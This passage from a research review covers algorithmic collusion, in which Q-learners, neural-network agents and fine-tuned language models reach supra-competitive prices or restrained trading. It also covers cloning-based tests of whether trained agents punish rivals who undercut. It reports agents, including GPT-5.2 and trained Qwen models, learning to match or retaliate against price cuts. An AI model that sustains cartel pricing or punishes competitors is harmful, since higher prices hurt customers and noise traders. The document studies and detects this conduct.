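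The agents could have avoided these losses despite their private information. For example, the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. Both agents could work out from their instructions that $2.10 was always acceptable to both. If both named $2.10 in every round, they would always trade and neither could gain by naming another price, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The game also has equilibria without trade, in which each side makes impossible demands because the other does.

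The self-play experiment compares the models only before and after training, so it does not show whether the lost deals came from a deadlock that more training would have ended. It also used a smaller model and a different bargaining game from the first study. To find out whether the recovery in the first study depended on the fixed seller, researchers would have to repeat that run several times with a seller that also learns.

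## Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices

Two shops that sell similar goods would both earn more if they kept their prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. When learning programs set the prices in simulated markets, they often settle on prices well above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Each program learns while its rival is also learning, unlike the trained buyer in the haggling experiment, which faced a seller that did not learn. In some runs the programs punish price cuts, which can make high prices a best response. In others, prices stay high because the programs never learned that undercutting pays.

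### A market with two firms

Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms whose products are close substitutes. In each period both firms choose a price at the same time, and customers buy one of the products or neither. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁, because each unit costs 1 to produce. The same formula with the prices swapped applies to firm 2.

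If the firms met only once, each would charge about 1.47 in Nash equilibrium. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. These are the profits per period that the formula gives:

| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charge 1.47** | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| **Both charge 1.92** | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| **Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.92** | 0.410 | 0.202 |

If a rival charges 1.92, a firm's most profitable price for that period is 1.66. Charging 1.66 earns it 0.07 more profit than matching the rival, so neither firm would charge 1.92 if they set prices only once.

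If the firms compete repeatedly, they can sustain the monopoly price of 1.92. Suppose both charge 1.92 after a period in which both charged 1.92 or both charged 1.47, and charge 1.47 otherwise. A firm that undercuts gains 0.07, then loses about 0.11 in the next period, when both charge 1.47, so undercutting is unprofitable at any discount factor above about two thirds. The punishment is credible because 1.47 is already the best reply to 1.47, and a firm that charged anything else would only prolong the punishment. The rule is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it needs only one period of memory. It is the pricing version of Pavlov, also known as "win-stay, lose-shift". With grim trigger, the firms can sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above about 0.4.

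High prices are consistent with rational play when firms are patient and can see each other's past prices. Firms would depart from rational play if they kept prices high when nothing deterred a price cut.

### What the Q-learners learned

Calvano and colleagues gave each Q-learner 15 possible prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92, and a memory of both firms' last prices, so its table had 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and treated a session as finished once neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. For combinations in the middle of the range tested, this took 850,000 periods on average.

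They measured the result by the profit gain

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is a firm's average profit, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. Depending on the learning settings, Δ averaged between 70 and 90 per cent. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to their earlier level.

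For one setting with extensive exploration, they checked every session against exact best responses. In about half of the sessions, both firms were playing a best response along the path of play, and the average firm could have raised its payoff by only 0.2 per cent. The profit gain was about 85 per cent whether or not the pair was in equilibrium, so high prices did not depend on mistakes. Subgame-perfect play was very rare, but the average loss from not playing a best response was below 2 per cent across all states, including those never reached in play.

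Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Learners without memory stayed close to competitive prices. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell from more than 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Contrary to theory, it rose slightly at even lower discount factors, perhaps because the discount factor also affects how quickly Q-values change.

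The programs set the same constant price for both firms in only 28 per cent of sessions. In 12 per cent, prices cycled over three or more periods, and hardly any of the pairs of programs in those sessions were in equilibrium.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives further evidence that Q-learners can learn to punish deviations effectively. Its pricing algorithm learned through self-play to reward mutual cooperation and to punish a deviation for one period. The researchers then fixed this strategy and tested whether people would delegate their pricing to it.

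### High prices without memory

Learners that cannot see past prices cannot punish a rival, but Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that they can still spend most of their time on a dominated action. They argue that two independent learners tend to switch actions at almost the same time, so each mostly sees what an action earns when the other takes it too. They call this spontaneous coupling.

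Suppose two agents play the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each ignores the future and keeps one estimate of the reward for cooperating and one for defecting. After each round, an agent updates only the estimate for the action it took. The new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the reward. Both agents start with estimates of 2.5 for cooperating and 2.9 for defecting, so both defect and earn 1.

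| Rounds of joint defection | Estimate for defecting | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for cooperating if agents updated it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.90 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| **1** | 2.71 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| **2** | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.03 |
| **3** | 2.39 | 2.50 | 1.82 |

After three rounds, both agents estimate that defecting is worse than cooperating, so they switch. They now earn 3 each, which raises their estimates for cooperating towards 3. Neither has learned that cooperating against a defector earns 0, because neither has tried it.

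The last column shows what would happen if each agent also updated its estimate for the action it had not taken, using the reward that action would have earned. The estimate for cooperating would fall along with the estimate for defecting, and the agents would keep defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners that adjust all their estimates at the same pace learn the dominant action in any game where every player has one, provided all actions keep occurring.

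### When only one agent explores

Joint cooperation does not last, because agents occasionally try defecting. Suppose both agents' estimates are 3 for cooperating and 2.39 for defecting. Agent A tries defecting while B cooperates, earns 5, and raises its estimate for defecting to 2.65. Two more such trials raise it to 2.88 and then 3.09. If the trials are far enough apart, B's estimate for cooperating recovers to 3 after each one. A now prefers to defect, because 3.09 exceeds its estimate of 3 for cooperating. The table shows what happens next, with no further exploration.

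| Round | A's action | B's action | A's estimates after the round (cooperate, defect) | B's estimates after the round (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Defect | Cooperate | 3.00, 3.28 | 2.70, 2.39 |
| **2** | Defect | Cooperate | 3.00, 3.46 | 2.43, 2.39 |
| **3** | Defect | Cooperate | 3.00, 3.61 | 2.19, 2.39 |
| **4** | Defect | Defect | 3.00, 3.35 | 2.19, 2.25 |
| **5** | Defect | Defect | 3.00, 3.11 | 2.19, 2.12 |
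| **6** | Defect | Cooperate | 3.00, 3.30 | 1.97, 2.12 |
| **7** | Defect | Defect | 3.00, 3.07 | 1.97, 2.01 |
| **8** | Defect | Defect | 3.00, 2.87 | 1.97, 1.91 |
| **9** | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3.00, 2.87 | 2.07, 1.91 |

Defecting earns A 5 per round until B stops cooperating. Both then lower their estimates of what defecting earns, and by round 9 they are cooperating again. B has no memory of what A did and was only following its own estimates, though to an observer this looks like a brief price war that punished A.

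A's estimate for cooperating stays at 3 throughout, because A never cooperates while B defects. If A had explored by cooperating in round 4, it would have earned nothing and lowered that estimate to 2.70. Frequent exploration produces many such corrections and can end the cycle.

Banchio and Mantegazza calculated how much exploration this takes. In their version of the dilemma, each agent has two dollars and can put them into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the agents split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual. If the agents start with equal estimates and act at random with probability ε, the cooperative pattern can persist only if

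ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8, the threshold for ε is two thirds, well above the 0.1 or less that researchers typically use. At ε = 0.1, the pattern can persist for any g above about 1.1. By the same analysis, agents in this pattern prefer cooperating about 86 per cent of the time at g = 1.2 and 99 per cent at g = 1.8. Simulations that did not assume equal starting estimates gave similar results.

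Banchio and Mantegazza applied the argument to two firms that can each charge either 0.5 or 2. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. A firm that undercuts earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing, so the low price is dominant. Learners that update their estimate only for the price they charged can stay at the high price, whereas learners that update their estimates for both prices end up at the low one.

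These high prices are a learning artefact, since a firm could earn more by undercutting and would face no retaliation. Learners without memory do not always settle on them, however. Those of Calvano and colleagues did not, which may be because they had only 15 table entries to fill in and explored for a long time.

### How randomness affects the outcome

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies bandit learners, which track only the average reward from each of their own actions and do not represent an opponent. The outcome depends on how often the two learners happen to make the same move.

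With the standard payoffs, let c be the share of an agent's cooperative moves that the other agent matched, and d the share of its defections that the other matched. Cooperating has earned 3c on average and defecting 5 − 4d, so cooperating looks better if

3c + 4d > 5

If the two always make the same move, c and d are both 1 and the left side is 7. If their moves are independent, c and d add up to 1, so the left side is at most 4 and defecting always looks better.

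Two copies of the same deterministic program that start with the same history always make the same move, so their histories stay the same. They therefore receive only the payoffs of 3 and 1, and Douglas and colleagues prove that they always learn to cooperate. The same is true of a popular family of bandit programs that give a bonus to actions they have rarely tried, even when they break ties at random, under a mild condition on the size of the bonus. Simulated games also ended in cooperation in 41.3 per cent of 73,000 runs where the two agents had different bonuses, and in 37.7 per cent of 71,000 runs where one agent started up to 99 rounds before the other.

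Some learners always keep a minimum probability for every action, for example by exploring at a fixed rate. Two such learners never learn to cooperate in the long run if both their policies converge.

That result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents also explored at a fixed rate. The difference probably lies in how the agents learn. A bandit that averages over n trials of an action moves its estimate by 1/n of the gap between the latest reward and the current estimate, so it makes larger changes for actions it has rarely tried. This compensates for the smaller number of trials, and coupling disappears because both estimates adapt at about the same pace. With a fixed step size, the estimate for the less-tried action adapts more slowly.

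When exploration fades, the agents can settle on either cooperation or defection. If it fades slowly, only about a quarter of an agent's cooperative moves meet cooperation, so cooperating averages roughly 0.75 in the standard dilemma, where mutual cooperation yields 3. Defecting eventually averages close to 1 as both agents do it, so they usually keep defecting. If mutual cooperation yielded more than 4, cooperating would average above 1, and the agents would usually switch to it, even after a long spell of competition.

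Firms have a reason to avoid the learners that reliably compete, because those learners never stop exploring and so keep charging prices already found to be poor. Douglas and colleagues also point out that banning programs from reacting to competitors' prices would not prevent this kind of collusion, since their learners never receive those prices as input.

### A proof that learners can reach Pavlov

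*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that two optimistic Q-learners that remember the last round and share one Q-table can move from always defecting to playing Pavlov.

The paper's example uses the pool game with g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.6. Mutual cooperation pays 3.6 and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector gets 3.8 and a lone cooperator 1.8. Mutual defection for ever is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, so the estimate for defecting after joint defection falls towards 5. If the untested estimate for cooperating after joint defection is above 5, the agents eventually try cooperating, and they do so together because they share a table of estimates.

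They then alternate, cooperating after joint defection and defecting after joint cooperation. Defecting after joint cooperation is worth 6.5 under this pattern. If the estimate for continuing to cooperate is higher, the agents switch again and cooperate from then on, which is worth 9. The starting estimates therefore mainly need to be between 5 and 6.5 for cooperating after joint defection, and between 6.5 and 9 for cooperating after joint cooperation.

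With random exploration, the agents reach either Pavlov or the alternating pattern with high probability if both the step size and the exploration rate are small enough. In the paper's experiments, cooperation failed at an exploration rate of 0.2. The proof also requires a discount factor above

(temptation − mutual cooperation) / (mutual cooperation − mutual defection)

where the temptation is the payoff of a lone defector. In the example this is 0.125. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 1, so no discount factor is high enough and the result does not apply.

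When the conditions hold, Pavlov is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the resulting cooperation is rational. The proof depends on the shared table. In earlier simulations, agents with separate tables also cooperated most of the time, though they switched between strategies.

### Faster learning with neural networks

Q-learning may be too slow to matter in real markets, since 850,000 periods would take almost a century if prices changed every hour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used the same market but replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates how profitable prices are and another chooses them. Trying one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the agents need fewer trials.

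Within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices, the agents' profit gain averaged about 30 per cent, with a range of 10 to 60 per cent across 100 runs. Frick then made each agent in turn undercut its rival for one period. The price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of these tests. In those cases the rival lowered its price for one period, and both prices then gradually recovered.

The 36 per cent figure is weaker evidence of learned collusion than it may seem, because a price cut can be unprofitable without any threat of punishment. A firm already charging the competitive price has nothing to gain from undercutting its rival. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to that level, 41 per cent of price cuts were unprofitable. The share fell to 29 per cent at 30,000 periods, then rose again as some agents learned to punish price cuts.

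Most of the profitable price cuts raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent or less, averaged over 100 periods, although each cut lasted for just one. If both firms charged the same price and had a profit gain of 30 per cent, an unpunished price cut would raise profit by about 1 per cent in that period, or 0.01 per cent over 100 periods. We would therefore expect small gains even without punishment. The small gains do show that these agents lost little profit through their mistakes, because their prices were not far above the competitive level.

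Frick also tried PPO, a policy-gradient method. Its agents learned quickly, reaching profit gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods, but they kept prices high whatever their rivals did and so did not punish price cuts.

### Collusion or a failure to learn

*Learning to Charge More* adopts two terms that Calvano and his co-authors used in 2023: genuine collusion, which rewards and punishments sustain, and spurious collusion, which is a failure to optimise. The experiments provide evidence of both. The best argument that the collusion is genuine is that Calvano and colleagues' learners were often in equilibrium and priced competitively when they could not punish. However, programs that cannot punish can also keep prices high, so high prices alone do not show which kind of collusion is present.

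The most informative check on a particular pair of trained programs is an exact test of whether each is a best response to the other. The high prices are rational if neither program can gain by changing its strategy.

Researchers can then force one firm to cut its price to find out what keeps prices high. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, warns that a rival's lower price is not necessarily a punishment, because firms in competitive markets also lower their prices in response to price cuts. Stronger evidence of punishment would be a response that reduces the responding firm's own short-run profit. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the most profitable reply to a competitor that stays at 1.66 is about 1.55. A firm that went down to 1.47 would give up some of its own profit to hurt the other.

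The response should also depend on what the other firm did. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in an October 2026 audit that Q-learners respond in much the same way to any deviation, which suggests that the response is not a real threat. Two such learners could still be in equilibrium if the response happened to make price cuts unprofitable.

### Whether high prices last

Once exploration ends, a high price can become permanent. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learners whose estimates all start at zero have a positive probability of locking in a high price, because they may never try undercutting it. They can also lock in the competitive price in the same way, so the order in which they happen to try prices can decide the outcome.

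Changing one of the sellers may break the pattern. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, analysed a market in which the cheapest of N sellers gets all the customers and the highest possible price is 1. The sellers begin in an equilibrium of the repeated game. If one whose profit is no higher than the median switches to a no-regret strategy, the average market price falls to at most about

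(1 + ln N) / N

The limit is 0.33 with ten sellers but 0.85 with two, so replacing one of two colluding programs may lower the price only a little. The limit assumes that the remaining sellers keep their old strategies. If they can adapt, prices may stay high however many sellers there are.

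## Traders that trade too little, and a test of whether anyone punishes cheating

Firms that set prices can see what their rivals charge, but a trader in a financial market may see only a price that reflects everyone's orders, including random ones. This makes it hard to tell whether a rival has ordered more than its share. Reinforcement learners in simulated markets of this kind still earn more than they would in equilibrium. Often this is because they learned to avoid large orders after unlucky results, not because they learned that rivals would retaliate. Researchers can distinguish these causes by forcing a trained agent to cheat and measuring how its rival reacts.

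### The Kyle market

Albert Kyle's 1985 model is the standard description of trading on private information. In the version that Tran and Yu use, an asset has a new value v in each period, measured from its average, so v can be negative. Informed traders learn v and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders, who know nothing about v, add a random order u. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, y, and sets the price

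p = λy

where λ is the effect of one unit of orders on the price. A trader that orders x earns (v − p)x. A larger order brings in profit on more units but also moves the price towards v, which reduces the profit on each one.

A trader's intensity is its order per unit of value. At an intensity of 0.71, it buys 0.71 units when v is 1 and sells 1.42 when v is −2. If v and u both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone informed trader does best at an intensity of 1. With two informed traders, the Nash equilibrium intensity is 0.71 each. If they formed a cartel to maximise their joint profit, each would trade at an intensity of 0.53.

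With two traders, Tran and Yu usually fix λ at about 0.47. A trader with intensity b₁ whose rival has intensity b₂ then earns on average

b₁[1 − 0.47(b₁ + b₂)]

which gives these profits per period:

| | Trader 1's profit | Trader 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both trade 0.71** | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| **Both trade 0.53** | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| **Trader 1 trades 0.80, trader 2 trades 0.53** | 0.298 | 0.199 |

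The cartel's members earn an eighth more than they would in equilibrium, but either could gain by trading 0.80 instead. As in the pricing game, restraint can be rational if the market repeats and the traders can see each other's orders. Grim trigger then sustains the cartel at any discount factor above about 0.53.

### How bad luck makes traders cautious

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) trained Q-learners in an extended Kyle market. The learners earned more than the competitive profit under a wide range of conditions. In many of those conditions, the cause was what the researchers call over-pruning bias, in which learners give up aggressive orders because noise has made those orders look bad.

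For example, suppose that v is 1, the rival orders 0.71, and a learner is choosing between orders of 0.71 and 0.53. The larger order earns 0.236 on average and the smaller one 0.221. The learner starts with correct estimates of both averages, has a learning rate of 0.15, and gives no weight to future earnings. It places the larger order in a period when the noise traders happen to buy or sell 2 units.

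| | Noise traders sell 2 | Noise traders buy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit from the larger order** | 0.90 | −0.43 |
| **New estimate for the larger order** | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| **Estimate for the smaller order** | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| **Next choice** | Larger order | Smaller order |

If good luck makes its estimate for the larger order too high, the learner keeps placing that order, and further experience brings the estimate back towards 0.236. If bad luck lowers the estimate to 0.14, the learner switches to the smaller order, and the estimate stays wrong unless the learner tries the larger order again.

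Noise affects the smaller order less, because each unit of noise changes the profit by λ times the order, which is 0.33 for the larger order and 0.25 for the smaller. If the noise traders now buy another 2 units, the estimate for the smaller order falls only to 0.146, still above the 0.136 for the larger one. Over many periods, learners tend to settle on orders whose profits vary less. Dou and colleagues compare this to risk aversion, although nothing in the learners' reward penalises risk.

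When both traders become cautious, both profit, mainly at the noise traders' expense. Yet each could earn more by trading more aggressively, so their restraint is an artefact of how they learn. It is also a self-confirming equilibrium, because the traders no longer test the orders they have given up. The bias grows with the learning rate, because a higher rate gives recent outcomes more weight and makes the estimates noisier.

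Tran and Yu reproduced the bias with a single Q-learner, which had no rival to collude with. When it ignored the future, it traded less than the optimal intensity of 1 by about

0.91√α

where α is the learning rate. At α = 0.15 the shortfall is 0.35, so the learner traded at about 0.65. The shortfall was smaller for learners that gave more weight to future rewards.

### When threats can hold a cartel together

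Dou and colleagues also found learners that sustain high profits through threats, using what economists call a price-trigger strategy. The learners trade cautiously while the price stays near the level that joint restraint would produce. If the price moves far from that level, they trade aggressively for a while, which reduces everyone's profits.

Threats to punish cheating work only if the price reveals enough about total orders to expose a cheater, and if informed orders move the price little enough to leave profits worth protecting. Dou and colleagues prove that, with rational traders, these conditions cannot both hold when noise is high or when prices track the asset's value closely. Threats therefore arise only in markets with little noise and many investors who ignore information about the asset. In other markets, the learners' high profits come from over-pruning.

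| | Threats | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| **Where it arises** | Low noise and prices that track value poorly | High noise or prices that track value closely |
| **Effect of less noise on the learners' extra profit** | Rises | Falls |
| **Effect of more patient learners** | Rises | Little change |
| **Who mainly loses** | Investors who ignore information | Noise traders |

Cheating is hard to detect when noise is high. Tran and Yu calculate that a cartel member that switches to its best response adds about 0.27 units to total orders when v is 1, while the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 1. They instructed two copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to keep their combined intensity at 0.70 and to punish whenever total orders looked too large. Noise triggered so many punishments that their combined intensity averaged 0.97, but they still did not respond measurably to real cheating.

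A trading firm could presumably escape over-pruning by using a better algorithm. Dou and colleagues argue that it would not want to, because its competitors would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. Their simulations do not test this, since all the traders had to use the same algorithm with the same settings. A firm would have a reason to upgrade if its competitors took some time to copy it.

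The columnist Aaron Brown, in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), objects to calling any of this "collusion", because colluding means having a secret agreement and the researchers say there was none. Tran and Yu's definition does not depend on agreement. They say a cartel exists only if a member that cheats ends up worse off because of how the others respond. This definition covers effective threats but not over-pruning.

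### Cloning a market to test for punishment

To apply this definition, Tran and Yu clone a running market and force one agent in the clone to deviate for one period. The clone includes the agents' histories, any notes they have written and all future random draws. For example, if two firms both charge 1.81 and one is forced to drop to 1.63 in the clone, a rival that fully matches the cut charges 1.63 one period later in the clone and 1.81 in the original.

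The researchers first checked the method by cloning markets without introducing a deviation in either copy. For language models they ran themselves, the rival made the same choice in both copies 94 to 98 per cent of the time. For models they reached through OpenAI's servers, the figure was only 23 to 45 per cent, which makes those results noisier but does not bias them.

Even a firm that maximises only its current profit lowers its price when a rival does. In this pricing game, it lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that and the cut is unprofitable for the rival. They also test agents that care only about the current period, which have no reason to punish, and agents already known to punish.

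The method did detect agents known to punish. Q-learners in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues responded to a rival's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the rival lost money. They also cut their prices after a rival raised its price.

Q-learners in the Kyle market behaved differently. Tran and Yu measure their trading with an index

Δ = (B − Bᴺ) / (Bᶜ − Bᴺ)

where B is the traders' combined intensity, Bᴺ its equilibrium value and Bᶜ its cartel value. The index is 0 in equilibrium and 1 for a cartel. Across 600 markets, the Q-learners averaged 0.86, so they had closed most of the gap. But when one of them was forced to trade harder, its rival did not react at all, and the deviator gained 23 per cent of a period's equilibrium profit.

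Learners that ignored the future scored 1.24 on the index, trading even less than a cartel would. Threats of punishment cannot explain why they traded so little, because they gave no weight to later losses. When the learners also updated their estimates for the orders they had not placed, a change that had worked for Banchio and Mantegazza's learners, the index fell to −0.10, close to equilibrium.

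In a market with a tenth of the noise, the Q-learners did respond to cheating, as Dou and colleagues would predict, but too weakly to deter it. Deviating was still profitable, although the gain was only about 1 per cent of a period's equilibrium profit.

### A fixed rule that looks like a cartel

Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to trade against copies of itself. It learned to order exactly the value shown in its prompt, an intensity of 1. Whether this looks competitive or collusive depends on the market's depth, s, which is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders divided by that of the asset's value. Orders move the price less in a deeper market, so the equilibrium and cartel intensities both rise in proportion to s, while the model's stays at 1.

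If I traders each use a fixed intensity b, the index is

Δ = [2I / (I − 1)] × (1 − b√I / s)

For two traders with b = 1 and s = 2, this gives

Δ = 4 × (1 − 1.414/2) ≈ 1.17

The same rule produces very different scores in other markets:

| Depth | Equilibrium intensity | Cartel intensity | Intensity under the rule | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1 | −1.66 |
| **1.41** | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
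| **2** | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1 | 1.17 |
| **4** | 2.83 | 2.12 | 1 | 2.59 |

The trained model scored 1.18 at a depth of 2, and a separate run scored −1.62 at a depth of 1. At a depth of 2, the pair earned about 1.15 times the equilibrium profit, as much as a cartel would. But the model traded the same way when it was alone, and it learned the same rule when its training ignored future profits. Its rival did not respond at all to a deviation, and deviating would have raised profit by 24 per cent of one period's equilibrium profit.

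The training method, GRPO, helps to explain why the model kept this rule. GRPO, which was also used for the haggling buyer, updates the model only from differences between attempts in a group. Once every attempt in a group is identical, training cannot move the model away from the rule.

Language models can follow such rules without any training in trading. Two untrained copies of Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 at a depth of 0.5 and 1.37 at a depth of 2, because they barely adjusted their orders. GPT-5.5 did adjust its orders and scored almost exactly 0 at both depths. In 140 forced-deviation tests of language models that were not told to punish, only two responses were significantly above zero, about as many as expected by chance.

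### What language models learned from different rivals

Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B in the pricing game, where the cost is 1, the equilibrium price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Before training, the model charged far more than a monopolist would and earned 13 per cent of the equilibrium profit. The behaviour it learned depended on the rival it trained against. The table shows how each trained model behaved when paired with a copy of itself. It gives the gain from a 10 per cent price cut as a multiple of one period's equilibrium profit.

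| Training rival | Usual price | Copy's response to the cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A copy of itself** | 1.50 | None | −0.08 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.00 | None | 0.39 |
| **A rival that cheats** | 2.00 | Full match | −0.18 |

The last row describes the first of nine training runs with the cheating rival.

In self-play, the model learned another fixed rule, which was to add 0.50 to its cost. This was close to the equilibrium markup of 0.47. When the researchers multiplied all costs and prices by ten, the equilibrium markup rose to 4.73, but the model still added 0.50 and its profit fell to 11 per cent of the equilibrium level.

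The tit-for-tat rival charged whatever the model had charged in the previous period, so it would match any price cut. A model trained to value future profits therefore learned to keep its price high, which is a good response to tit-for-tat. It did not learn to punish price cuts, because tit-for-tat never cuts its price first. When two copies of this model play each other, both charge high prices but neither would punish the other for undercutting, so the pair is not in equilibrium.

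The cheating rival normally charged the monopoly price, but from the third period on it undercut that price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods. The model learned to match these cuts by copying the rival's last price. Matching was immediately profitable because the rival usually returned to the monopoly price, which made the model the cheaper seller.

When two copies of this model met, copying became a form of punishment. A 10 per cent cut gained the deviator 0.395 periods of equilibrium profit, and having it copied in the next period cost 0.434. If the two copies kept passing the cut back and forth, the total at a discount factor γ would be

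(0.395 − 0.434γ) / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.95 this is −0.18, but it becomes positive once γ falls below about 0.91, so the deterrent is weak. It also fails against small price cuts. The copies charge slightly more than a monopolist would, so a cut of 2 or 5 per cent raises profit even when the other copy matches it.

The copies held a high price and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of the nine runs, and only narrowly in two of those. In three others they held a high price, but the cut was profitable. In the remaining two, they pushed each other's prices down to cost or below.

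The tit-for-tat pair and the pairs that enforced high prices charged the same prices and earned the same profits, so an observer of normal trading could not have told them apart. The forced deviation revealed the difference. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, the model trained against the cheater matched a price cut by its rival, and the one trained against tit-for-tat ignored one.

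### The price war that would have paid

The best response to the cheating rival was a price war, which would have stopped it from cheating for ten periods. To start one, the model had to respond with a price at least 0.1 below both the rival's cheating price and the equilibrium price. A price of 1.34 was low enough in every case. Charging it cost 27 per cent of one period's equilibrium profit, but starting a war after each cheat would have earned 5 per cent more over a 16-period game than matching the rival's price or any other alternative.

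None of the nine runs learned to answer a cheat with the war price, because the model tried it too rarely, only 5 to 23 times per run in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. Credit assignment was not the obstacle. One war early in a game would have earned about a full period's equilibrium profit more than a match, so training would have reinforced it strongly. Pommerman agents, by comparison, stop placing bombs after trying them and dying.

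A learner that explores more can learn the price war. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price at random, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language model. With a similar amount of experience, they learned it in only one of 50 runs.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war and trained it on the result. The model learned to start wars in all four runs, and by the end they made up 30 to 58 per cent of its own responses. It did not learn them when Tran and Yu forced the wars during play but left them out of the training update. Most of the learned wars were tied to the situation in which they had been forced, such as a cut from the monopoly price or the first few periods of a game. Two copies of the model went to war over a 10 per cent cut from their usual price in only one run.

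These models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, but larger ones might not explore better. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters tried the war in at most 1.5 per cent of their answers.

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was the only pricing model that punished price cuts without special training or instructions to do so. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have matched about 37 per cent of it. When told to consider only the current period, it matched 45 per cent, so the stronger response depended on taking future periods into account. Even so, only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices.

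A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it punishes. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and some other models that never retaliated mentioned them in up to 16 per cent. In a trading experiment where agents could message each other, Qwen3-8B agents proposed acting together in about four fifths of their messages but never threatened a rival that traded too much, and no agent responded to a deviation.

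### Punishment between agents selling the same asset

Punishment did appear in a different kind of trading game. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of agents that each had to sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. Selling 10 units lowers the price by 0.02 in that period and by 0.01 in every later one, so each agent gains by selling before the other pushes the price down. In equilibrium both sell heavily at the start, although they would earn more in total if each sold 10 units per period.

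Each agent learned with PPO, using its own neural network. The agents could see past prices and their own past trades, but not each other's trades. In all ten pairs, both agents sold more slowly than in equilibrium and had lower trading costs, though not as low as if they had sold equal amounts in every period.

Koulouris and Campajola averaged the agents' trades into one schedule and trained a new agent against an opponent that always followed it. The new agent reduced its costs in every run, so restraint was not a best response to an opponent that never reacts. They then forced one agent in each original pair to make the first trade of this profitable deviation and let it follow its own policy afterwards.

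From the second period to the fifth, the other agent sold more than usual, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, this cost the deviator more than it had gained by deviating. But the cases are far from independent. They come from ten pairs, with each agent deviating in 500 test episodes, and the tests had almost no random price movement, so the episodes for a given pair barely differed. The extra sales were also small, at most about a tenth of a unit in any period.

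Koulouris and Campajola found other selling plans that would have earned the responding agent more and hurt the deviator less, so the response was more than an attempt to limit losses. It left the responding agent's own costs about the same as if it had not reacted. Because a better reply was available, the threat fails the test of subgame perfection, even though it deterred this deviation. The researchers tested no other forced deviation and did not train a new agent against the reacting policies, so a different deviation might still have been profitable.

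During training, similar deviations became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then declined, as did the extra selling that followed them. Koulouris and Campajola suggest that the agents learned to avoid deviations that brought punishment. A simpler explanation for part of the decline could be that the training schedule steadily reduced exploration until episode 30,000, giving agents fewer chances to stray from their usual first trade.

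The near absence of noise makes cheating much easier to detect here than in the Kyle market, and is one of the conditions under which Dou and colleagues found threats. An earlier study by Lillo and Macrì, *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), suggests that low costs do not require so little noise during training. Most of the pairs of agents trained with substantial noise still had costs below the equilibrium level when tested with almost none. Lillo and Macrì did not force any agent to deviate, so it is unknown whether threats kept those costs low.

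## Teammates that stop contributing when the reward is shared

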